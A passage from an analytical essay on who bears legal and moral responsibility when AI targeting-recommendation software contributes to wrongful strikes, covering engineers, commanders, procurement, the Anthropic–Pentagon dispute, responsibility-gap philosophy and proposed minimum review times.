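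The outcomes seem to have differed because in Kunduz investigators could point to rules that particular people had broken, while in Kabul they described a process that had gone wrong without finding any one person negligent. The difference does not seem to reflect how avoidable the deaths were, since the team in Kabul had hours to watch the car. An analyst who follows an instruction to accept the software's output resembles the staff in Kabul, because he has done what the procedure required. Disciplinary investigators who look for departures from procedure will miss an officer who wrote a bad procedure.

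The International Criminal Court did not intervene either. Afghanistan joined the court in 2003, so the court had jurisdiction over crimes committed there, including any by Americans. In 2021 its prosecutor decided to focus on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and gave alleged crimes by American forces a lower priority.

A case over Minab could be easier to bring than one over Kabul. According to Just Security, a court-martial for dereliction would be possible if investigators could identify who failed to update the target data. Later reports of bypassed warnings describe something more definite than a failure to update. If the Pentagon's records show who chose to bypass the warnings, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

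## The responsibility of engineers, companies and procurement officials

A commander who tells analysts not to recheck anyone scoring above 0.9 relies on engineers' decisions about what the score measures. The engineers made those decisions perhaps years earlier, and procurement officials accepted them when they bought the system. Such decisions can restrict a reviewer as tightly as an order does, but the law has few ways to hold the people who make them accountable.

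### How design limits the reviewer

The people who label the training data in effect decide who counts as a militant. If their definition is too wide, as one source said Lavender's was, a reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell. Bo stresses that many people share in this work, from the programmers who set the basic parameters to the workers who label the data.

The score threshold affects both the number of errors and the time available to find them. Five analysts working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes a day, or 24 minutes per name if the threshold produces 100 names a day. If a lower threshold produces 300, they have eight minutes per name, and the added names are more likely to be wrong. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that this kind of filtering moves discretion from battlefield commanders towards the people who set the thresholds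 and choose the training data.

Reviewers can catch only the errors that the evidence in front of them reveals. An analyst who sees a satellite image without its date has no reason to suspect that the barracks it shows has since become a school.

Engineers can design a warning about old intelligence so that one click clears it, or so that the target stays off the list until someone enters the date of a newer image. The first design lets a reviewer in a hurry dismiss the warning without rechecking the target. Under the second, if half of 1,000 entries are old and each takes ten minutes to recheck, staff will need about 83 hours, and a commander may ask for a way to clear all the warnings at once.

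The default button influences analysts' decisions on a smaller scale. If an analyst can approve a target in a second but must type for two minutes to reject one, rejecting 20 targets takes 40 minutes. In the incentive model above, this extra time penalizes rejection even if no superior does.

If the system records only that someone approved a target, investigators can't tell from the log after a strike whether the review took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Scharf and Bazzy add that if the software has changed since the strike, investigators may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

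Contracts and settings for targeting systems are mostly secret, so the table shows a plausible division of labour and does not describe any particular system.

| Design choice | Who usually decides | Who could best foresee the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data scientists, using categories from intelligence officers | Anyone who tested the model on known civilians |
| Score threshold | The intelligence unit or its commander | Officers who have seen the error rate at each score |
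| Evidence on the screen | Company designers, sometimes with changes by the unit | Designers who have watched analysts at work, and the analysts |
| Whether users can dismiss warnings | Procurement officials, who write the requirement | Officials who know how many entries are old |
| Default button | Interface designers | The same designers, who study what people click |
| What the system logs | Procurement officials and security staff | Investigators and lawyers, if anyone asks them |

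The person who could foresee a bad result often lacks the authority to prevent it. An engineer may know that a third of the names a system scores between 70 and 80 are wrong, but not know that a unit has lowered its threshold to 70. The officer who lowered it may never have seen the test results. The officer can no longer plead ignorance once the engineer hands over those results, but if the engineer's manager withholds them, more of the blame belongs to the manager.

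The developers and users of Lavender apparently belonged to the same armed force, so one chain of command could have brought together what each group knew. When a company supplies the software, the contract has to provide for sharing that knowledge.

### Criminal liability for suppliers

International criminal law can hold people responsible even if they only supplied the means of a crime. In 1946 a British military court tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a poison gas sold as a pesticide, to Auschwitz. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, after prosecutors argued that both knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser had said there was no evidence that Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the supply.

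Engineers who build targeting software are usually in a different position from Tesch, because they are selling a tool with lawful uses to a government that says it attacks only military targets. They may still resemble Drosihn, who knew the product well but had no say over its sale.

The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it. On the usual reading, an engineer who wants the contract, or wants the army to win, does not have that purpose even if he expects the software to cause some wrongful deaths. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only that the helper knew his acts would assist the crime.

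Article 25 also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose. For this form of liability, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime is enough. If an intelligence chief tells an engineer that he wants civil defence workers killed, and the engineer adjusts the software to list them, the engineer could be liable even if he dislikes the plan.

Suppose instead that the engineer finds in testing that the software lists many hospital porters as militants. His manager delivers it anyway, and analysts who trust it approve strikes on several porters. The manager may have been reckless, but the analysts believed they were attacking militants, so they probably committed no war crime that he could have assisted. Commanders whose subordinates make honest mistakes are protected for the same reason.

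### The "digital subordinates" proposal

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to remove that obstacle by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design and test the software properly. The duty to prevent crimes would require people to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the system. Developers, procurement officers and operators would count as commanders of the part of the system they control, and could be guilty if they should have known what it would do.

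They also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contributed to an unlawful attack could be convicted as accessories. They argue that both ideas would work through new interpretations of existing law. They doubt that states would agree to a new treaty, and warn that reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken them.

The proposal draws attention to people such as developers who have seen the test results and procurement officers who waived a test. They may understand the danger better than an analyst who has 20 seconds to review a score. The proposal would also prevent a commander from escaping liability merely because he kept his analysts ignorant.

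Scharf and Bazzy accept that the software has no state of mind, and they do not want to give it legal personality. If an analyst made an honest mistake, a court would therefore have to pretend that someone had committed a crime. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy might reply that this restriction does not cover the rules on who answers for a crime. They would still have to read "forces", the word in the rule on military commanders, as including a computer program.

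Command responsibility also requires effective control, which many developers lack. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its limits on use. The version of Claude for national security work has a monitor that assigns risk scores to users' requests, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A developer in that position could not stop a strike. Engineers who work beside the analysts and adjust the thresholds themselves would have more control, and a procurement officer may have some until the last payment.

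Scharf and Bazzy base their account of accessory liability on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Katanga helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro, but the majority did not consider him a principal perpetrator. Scharf and Bazzy compare his role to that of people who knowingly build or use a dangerous targeting system. Their comparison omits the judges' finding that the fighters meant to attack Bogoro's civilians and that Katanga knew it. A unit that means to kill militants and sometimes kills the wrong people does not share that purpose. The judgment would support prosecuting a programmer who helps a unit he knows is murdering civilians, but not prosecuting a programmer merely because his product is wrong 10% of the time.

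Scharf and Bazzy say that accessory liability would remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of how their systems work, but that depends on the standard of proof for knowledge. If prosecutors must prove that a developer knew of a problem, one who skips a test that might reveal it is less likely to be held liable than one who runs the test. Scharf and Bazzy sometimes write "knew or should have known", a standard that would solve this problem but goes beyond the text of Article 25. It could also make programmers guilty of war crimes for carelessness.

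Scharf and Bazzy reject a rival proposal for strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. Its supporters, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, draw on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that made members of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy answer that even this doctrine required the crime to be foreseeable, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it. They add that serious crimes have traditionally required a moral element. A milder form of that objection applies to their own proposal, which relies on negligence, a weak basis for convicting someone of a war crime.

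These duties make more sense as a basis for national law. A legislature could make it an offence to deliver targeting software without testing it or to hide a known defect. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the supplier skipped the test or hid the defect, and the penalty could match that fault.

### Civil suits and the contractor defences

A family suing a company does not have to prove a crime, but American law gives military contractors strong protection. The main case on defective designs, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who crashed into the sea and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed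 to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

These conditions give companies a reason to disclose problems with a warning that users can dismiss. If the Pentagon approved the detailed design and the company reported that users were clearing warnings in bulk, the company would probably be protected. If officials asked only for a "user-friendly" screen and the company chose the rest, the first condition might not be met. If the company hid its test results, the third condition would not be met.

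Families of people killed by a strike face a further barrier if they sue. Families of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, alleging among other things that the system was defectively designed. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* in 1992. American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and the judges extended that protection to the companies and held that it applied even though Congress had not declared war. Courts have disagreed about how far contractors share this protection, but a family from Minab that sued a software company would have to overcome the same argument.

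Procurement officials are even better protected. If someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, the government normally takes the employee's place as defendant and can then rely on its own immunity. An official who approved a bad design may face a reprimand or lose their job, but is unlikely to pay damages.

### Legal review before the software is used

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Software that recommends targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and whether it is a means or method of warfare is disputed.

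Scharf and Bazzy think systems such as Lavender and the Gospel need this kind of review, but they acknowledge that Article 36 does not bind Israel. Bo cites the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who argues that the design of such tools affects targeting decisions and whether they are reasonable. That is a good reason to count these tools as part of a method of warfare. But maps and spreadsheets also influence targeting, and lawyers could not review every new version of each. A workable rule might cover software that nominates or ranks people and places for attack and exclude programs that only store or display information.

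A review before first use would still miss later changes in how the system is used. A lawyer's approval of a system with a threshold of 90 and two human sources behind each name does not cover a threshold of 70 with no sources. The same software could pass review under the first set of rules and contribute to hundreds of wrongful deaths under the second. The review would have to cover the instructions to analysts and the time they have, and someone would have to repeat it when those changed. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release leaves little time for such reviews.

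### The responsibility of the state

In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do, whoever wrote the software. A government that supplies targeting software to another state can also be responsible if it knows the software is helping that state break the law.

Collecting compensation is much harder. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany over atrocities its forces committed in the Second World War, because states are generally immune from such suits abroad. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

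After the Vincennes shootdown, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, relying mainly on civil aviation treaties. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The makers of Aegis paid nothing to the families who had sued them. Iran would need a different legal basis for a case over the school strike in Minab, because civil aviation treaties would not apply.

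If a state does pay, taxpayers bear the cost. A company or official then has little reason to change a bad design unless the government also changes its contracts or disciplines its staff.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit in advance what a customer does with their software. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a supplier may attach such conditions to military use.

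American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers who might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors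 from doing business with it. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The war with Iran began the following day, while the military was still using Claude. The Pentagon later allowed up to 180 days to remove it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

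The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but the public has no such power over a company's terms of service. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

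The other, practical part is that a commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a lawful order breaches a supplier's contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) says that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told an appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

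Amodei had conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He told officials that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it feared that AI would enable kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

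Concern about reliability gives a company stronger grounds for setting a condition than concern about surveillance law, because engineers may know about failures that the buyer has not seen. Officials can test a claim about reliability and overrule it if they think it is wrong. Concern about surveillance law is more of a political judgment, and a company has no special authority to make it. The company can still decline to sell, as other suppliers can, but it has a weaker claim to have its view adopted as policy.

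A warning like Amodei's also makes a failure foreseeable to the officials who receive it. If an official used the model for autonomous attacks despite the warning, and the attacks failed in the way the company had described, the official could not blame a hidden defect. The phrase "all lawful uses" does not settle who is responsible, because the software may perform badly at a use that is lawful in general.

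Anthropic's limit would probably not have prevented the practices reported in Gaza. If "autonomous" means that no human approves the attack, the limit allows an analyst to approve each name in 20 seconds. The limit was also only contractual, so the company depended on the Pentagon to honor it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, and it based its case on distrust of the company. Lin set aside the designation under one of the laws and the ban on contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. A Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according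 to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law was still in force.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The majority considered weighing the risks of new technology part of Hegseth's job. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full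 court in October to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November, and an appeal in the California case was open in October.

The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, but did not decide who should set the limits on military AI. A condition set by one company has little effect if the Pentagon can buy a similar model without it. Congress could write the same limit into law for every supplier, and the law would also bind the officials who use the software.

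## Whether responsibility disappears when the work is divided

If software recommends the wrong person as a target and a strike kills him, there may be nobody who can be legally punished, because the analyst believed the recommendation, the commander did not know it was wrong, and the supplier has legal protection. Some philosophers argue that in such cases nobody is morally to blame either. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible because no one had enough knowledge or control.

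### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, so control and responsibility pass from the manufacturer to the operator. This no longer holds for a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings.

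In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the choices of a machine that learns, and may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander did not control its choice either, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish him. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. In Sparrow's view, a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be unethical.

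Neither philosopher focused on software whose recommendations a person approves. Matthias mentions the idea of having an expert verify every diagnosis a cancer-detection machine makes, but dismisses it because the machine is meant for places without experts. Sparrow expects human approval to avoid the problem for some time. But he adds that "a version of the problem" arises when people depend on AI to identify targets, as a fighter pilot might when icons on a display mark friend and foe. He asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if an icon was wrong, and leaves the question open.

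For a decision-support system, the argument would have to run roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a wrongful killing only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The hurried operator had neither the knowledge nor the control.
3. The commander did not know which recommendations were wrong.
4. The engineer did not choose the strikes.
5. Therefore, nobody is to blame.

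The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else, such as an official who left a database uncorrected, was involved. The opening premise is too strong because people can be to blame for their own ignorance, so it matters why each person did not know. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent.

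### What the operator could know and refuse

A reviewer can see that software has reached a wrong conclusion without understanding how it got there. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A guard who watches the video can see that the person has no weapon. An operator who has the video, the time to watch it and the authority to refuse has both knowledge and control, so the premise that operators lack knowledge or control is true only when review is nominal.

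B., an Israeli officer, described 20-second checks on Lavender's output. Matthias says that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. But by the officers' account, the raw intelligence on each name existed and an analyst could have read it. If so, B.'s ignorance was avoidable and seems to have resulted mainly from the army's instructions.

Even a hurried operator realizes that he is approving attacks without knowing whether they are justified. He could object or ask for a transfer. He may reply that someone else would have approved the strike anyway, but Thompson rejects this excuse because any replacement could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson is right that the operator still took part in the killing. But the excuse may affect how harshly to judge him, since it is a lot to ask someone to sacrifice his career for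 a refusal that will save nobody.

### Knowing the risk without knowing the names

A commander who sets the rules for a thousand reviews decides how many errors will get through, and he can know roughly how many without knowing whom they will affect. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) uses this kind of knowledge to deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He says that a commander controls an outcome if he could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave it and would not occur if he didn't. A commander may have no control over a particular mistaken attack but still control the risk of one.

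In the incentive model above, quadrupling the penalty for delay raised the number of missed errors from 20 to 80 per 1,000 recommendations. A commander who imposes the heavier penalty controls whether more than 50 errors get through, even though he does not control whether a particular civilian is among the 80. Chance alone would almost never raise the 20 errors above 50 or reduce the 80 below it.

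By the same figures, 60 of the 80 people would have been safe under the lighter penalty, though nobody could say which 60. A bereaved family could tell the commander there was a 75% chance that his penalty had led to their relative's death. Even without proof, he could not honestly say that the death had nothing to do with him.

Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind, writing that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this does not guarantee against errors or help to settle who is responsible. He may be right about a manufacturer answering for one lift, but a commander choosing a rule for all reviews needs statistics more than the names of those responsible. Thompson similarly argues that executives do not have to foresee a particular subordinate's mistake to be responsible for it. It is enough that they should have known such mistakes were likely, for example because staff had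 strong incentives to finish quickly.

Himmelreich says only that control over a risk is part of what makes a commander responsible. Such control is not enough to make someone blameworthy. For example, a commander may shorten reviews because rockets are about to hit a town, and he may save more people than his staff kill by mistake.

The engineer's responsibility depends on what the manufacturer told the buyer. Sparrow thinks manufacturers can pass responsibility to the user by making a weapon's limitations clear. This implies that a manufacturer that hides a limitation keeps some of the responsibility, even though it never chooses a target. Matthias's point about unpredictable machines is weaker if engineers freeze the model before delivery. They still can't predict each error, but they can measure how often errors occur and in which groups of people.

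### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before they used targeting software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible. He later gave the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen explained that a list of "bad actors" would have torn the commission apart.

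A person does not become less blameworthy when others share the blame. If two officers both recognise that a building is a school and both let the strike go ahead, neither is only half to blame. But Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can be out of proportion to anything its members did wrong. Some of the failings behind the Minab strike may have been ordinary, yet more than 150 people died.

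The harm can be greater than the individual faults seem to account for, but this does not mean that nobody was at fault. Thompson suggests also looking at the people who had the knowledge and authority to correct a flawed process but failed to do so. Schulzke makes a similar reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility. Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that focusing on the human in the loop draws attention to the end of the process and away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

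### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for the control people need over a system if they are to remain responsible for what it does. Under the *tracking* condition, the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. For example, the arrival of children at a target should be able to change the outcome. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood it.

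Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates a failure of tracking. It classified the photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The reported check on Lavender's names had a similar flaw, because it responded to whether the target was male, which had almost no bearing on whether he was a militant.

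Under tracing, a person who lacks control over an outcome can still be responsible for it if they were responsible for losing that control. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases where one person creates another's predicament. In a well-known thought experiment, a captain threatens to have all his prisoners shot unless a visitor called Jim chooses one for execution. They follow the philosopher Frances Kamm in tracing responsibility for the threat to the captain, because he set up the choice.

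A commander who forbids analysts to question the software creates the conditions in which they act. Their ignorance may excuse them, but it can't excuse him, because he caused it. The system then fails the tracking condition, but the deaths still trace back to him. The gap argument goes wrong here because the operator's lack of control at the moment of approval doesn't show that nobody is responsible when someone else took that control away.

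In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in AI. He compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on the basis of an unverified report. The comparison is too harsh on a commander whose staff have tested the software thoroughly and found it almost always right. It is much fairer to a commander who bans the checks that would show whether the software is still right.

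Whoever forbids questioning or penalises delay therefore takes on responsibility for the errors this predictably lets through, but not for those that careful reviewers would also have missed, such as 20 of the 80 in the model. The pressure does not always come from one person. A commander may be passing on a deadline from his superiors, and analysts may hurry because their colleagues do. The people most responsible are then those who knew about the pressure and could have relieved it, which may include a superior who never gave an order about reviews.

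### The moral crumple zone

The public may still blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her argument is about perceived blame, not legal liability.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging. Yet many headlines blamed human error. News reports also concentrated on the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the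 autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted badly, but the aircraft's design had confused them. Each time one of them correctly lowered the nose, the stall warning came back on.

By contrast, newspapers blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display had told technicians that it had not delivered the dose, so they could not have known about the error. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to take the blame straight after a highly publicised accident, particularly if they knew something was wrong but could do little about it.

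The Patriot shootdown fits this pattern better than the Vincennes shootdown. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for a mistake that the system's design and his training had helped cause. Criticising the Vincennes' anti-air warfare officer was less obviously unfair, because he could have read the correct altitude on his own console.

Secrecy has so far kept the public from learning which operators were involved at Minab, and some headlines blamed the software. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone but, like a crumple zone, it could protect senior officials. Filler calls AI a potential "moral car wash" because it can let leaders feel that violence was technically authorised rather than their own decision.

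An operator deserves blame for carelessly approving a strike despite having the evidence, enough time to examine it and a realistic way to refuse. So does one who recognised a mistake and kept quiet to avoid trouble, though less so if the threatened penalty was severe. Blaming the operator does not clear anyone else. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. The driver should have been watching the road, but Uber also relied too heavily on her to do so.

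### Blame, liability, explanation and repair

Calling someone responsible for a wrongful killing can mean blaming them, or judging that they acted wrongly. It can also mean that they are legally liable, so the law can impose punishment, discipline or payment. Or it can mean that they owe the family an explanation, or repair in the form of an apology, compensation or a change that prevents more deaths.

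A person can owe an explanation without being at fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), discusses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks that people owe an answer if they caused a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The answer may be just an assurance that they did their best.

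By this test, many people owe an answer after a wrongful strike, so Kiener describes the problem with AI as an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This matters for Sparrow's argument, part of which is that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. They can be entitled to this even if nobody is to blame. But an analyst, a commander and an engineer may each give an honest account of only a small part of the process, and secrecy may stop all three from speaking to the family. In practice, the government would have to assemble the full explanation.

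In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This could give a victim's family someone to approach for explanation and repair. It works less well for blame, because a general cannot make himself guilty of another person's carelessness by volunteering. If a commander forbids questioning, however, that order is a reason to blame him whether or not he has volunteered.

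### One strike under two sets of rules

Suppose a system identifies a mechanic as a militant because he bought a second-hand phone from one. The file includes an intercepted call in which the militant says he has sold the phone. Reading the whole file takes ten minutes, and the mechanic will be asleep at home for hours. The engineers have warned the armed force in writing that the system often fails to detect when a phone changes hands. An analyst approves the recommendation, a commander orders the strike, and it kills the mechanic and his daughter.

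In one version, analysts have 15 minutes for each file and can question the software, and nobody holds rejections against them. The analyst stops reading halfway through and misses the call. In the other version, the commander has read the engineers' warning but has ordered staff to accept any score above 85 unless they can prove it wrong, and he reprimands anyone who takes more than a minute. The mechanic scores 91, and the analyst never opens the file.

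| | Questioning free | Questioning discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | | |
| Blame | Serious, for not reading evidence he had time to read | Slight, unless he had a safe way to object |
| Liability | Possibly discipline for neglect | Probably none |
| Explanation | What he read and why he stopped | That he did not open the file, and what his orders were |
| Repair | Admit the mistake and correct the file | List the other names he approved unread |
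| **Commander** | | |
| Blame | Slight, if he had good reason to trust the reviews | Serious, for banning a check he had time for |
| Liability | Probably none | Discipline, or possibly a criminal charge if recklessness is enough |
| Explanation | What his staff told him about the target | Why he banned the check and how many errors he expected |
| Repair | Support compensation and have similar names rechecked | Also withdraw the order and re-examine strikes made under it |
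| **Engineer** | | |
| Blame | Slight, because the warning was clear | Slight, unless he knew of the order and said nothing |
| Liability | Probably none | Probably none |
| Explanation | What the tests found and whom he told | The same |
| Repair | Make the software flag phones that may have changed hands | The same, and help find earlier errors |

The change in the rules moves most of the blame from the operator to the commander, but the operator, commander and engineer all owe the family an explanation in both versions. The state would normally pay any compensation. If the engineer had hidden the test results, he would deserve serious blame in both versions. The commander would then deserve less blame in the second version because he would not have known about the problem with phones, but he would still have to justify banning checks on software whose weaknesses he did not know.

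The commander might object that his order made no difference, since the analyst in the first version had 15 minutes and missed the call anyway. This may be true of the mechanic's death. Thompson would reply that an act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient causes. Otherwise, two people who each did enough to cause a death could both escape responsibility. The order also applied to every other name that scored above 85, and some of those files would have gone to analysts who read to the end.

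## Rules and procedures meant to make review effective

The analyst in the first version of the mechanic's case had time to read the whole file and still missed the intercepted call. Extra time helps reviewers who are rushed, but it does not make them read carefully, and it does little for those who are afraid to reject a target. These problems need different remedies, but hardly any published research tests those remedies on real targeting, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and airport security.

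### Minimum review times

The most direct remedy for haste is a minimum time between a recommendation and the attack. Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a five-second minimum in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Her rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as boats and vehicles. Commanders could waive it when they had an operational need, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells.

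Viteznik takes the lower limit from studies of drivers who resume control from an automated car. These drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding improves more slowly after about seven. She takes the upper limit from research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification much less effective.

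Neither comparison fits target review very well. A driver can see a hazard by looking up, but an analyst may have to open a file to learn that a phone has changed hands. The combat research, as Viteznik describes it, concerned information that arrived late. A reviewer who watches a live picture for ten seconds does not have that problem, so the research does not show that longer reviews do harm.

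The incentive model above gives a rough estimate of what five seconds of review could achieve. In the table, the quick check uses the same value of *k* as before (0.05), and the slow check, which might involve reading a file, takes ten times as long to find errors.

| Review time | Errors found, quick check | Errors found, slow check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 22% | 2% |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 10% |
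| 1 minute | 95% | 26% |
| 10 minutes | nearly 100% | 95% |

A five-second minimum would not have changed B.'s practice, since he already took 20 seconds. It would not have saved the school in Minab either, because staff prepared that target long before the launch. The rule would matter mainly where software can move from recommendation to attack almost immediately, as when an operator supervises armed drones searching for vehicles. There it might stop the operator from approving by reflex.

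Viteznik admits that a legal minimum of five seconds might not have prevented the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, in which the operator had less than ten seconds. She wants commanders to add time where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. But a commander could treat the minimum as sufficient, and an officer who had waited five seconds could claim to have followed the rule.

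The rule would take little staff time, about 83 minutes for 1,000 targets. A minimum of one minute per target would take nearly 17 hours. The time may be wasted, though, if reviewers spend it waiting for the button to become active.

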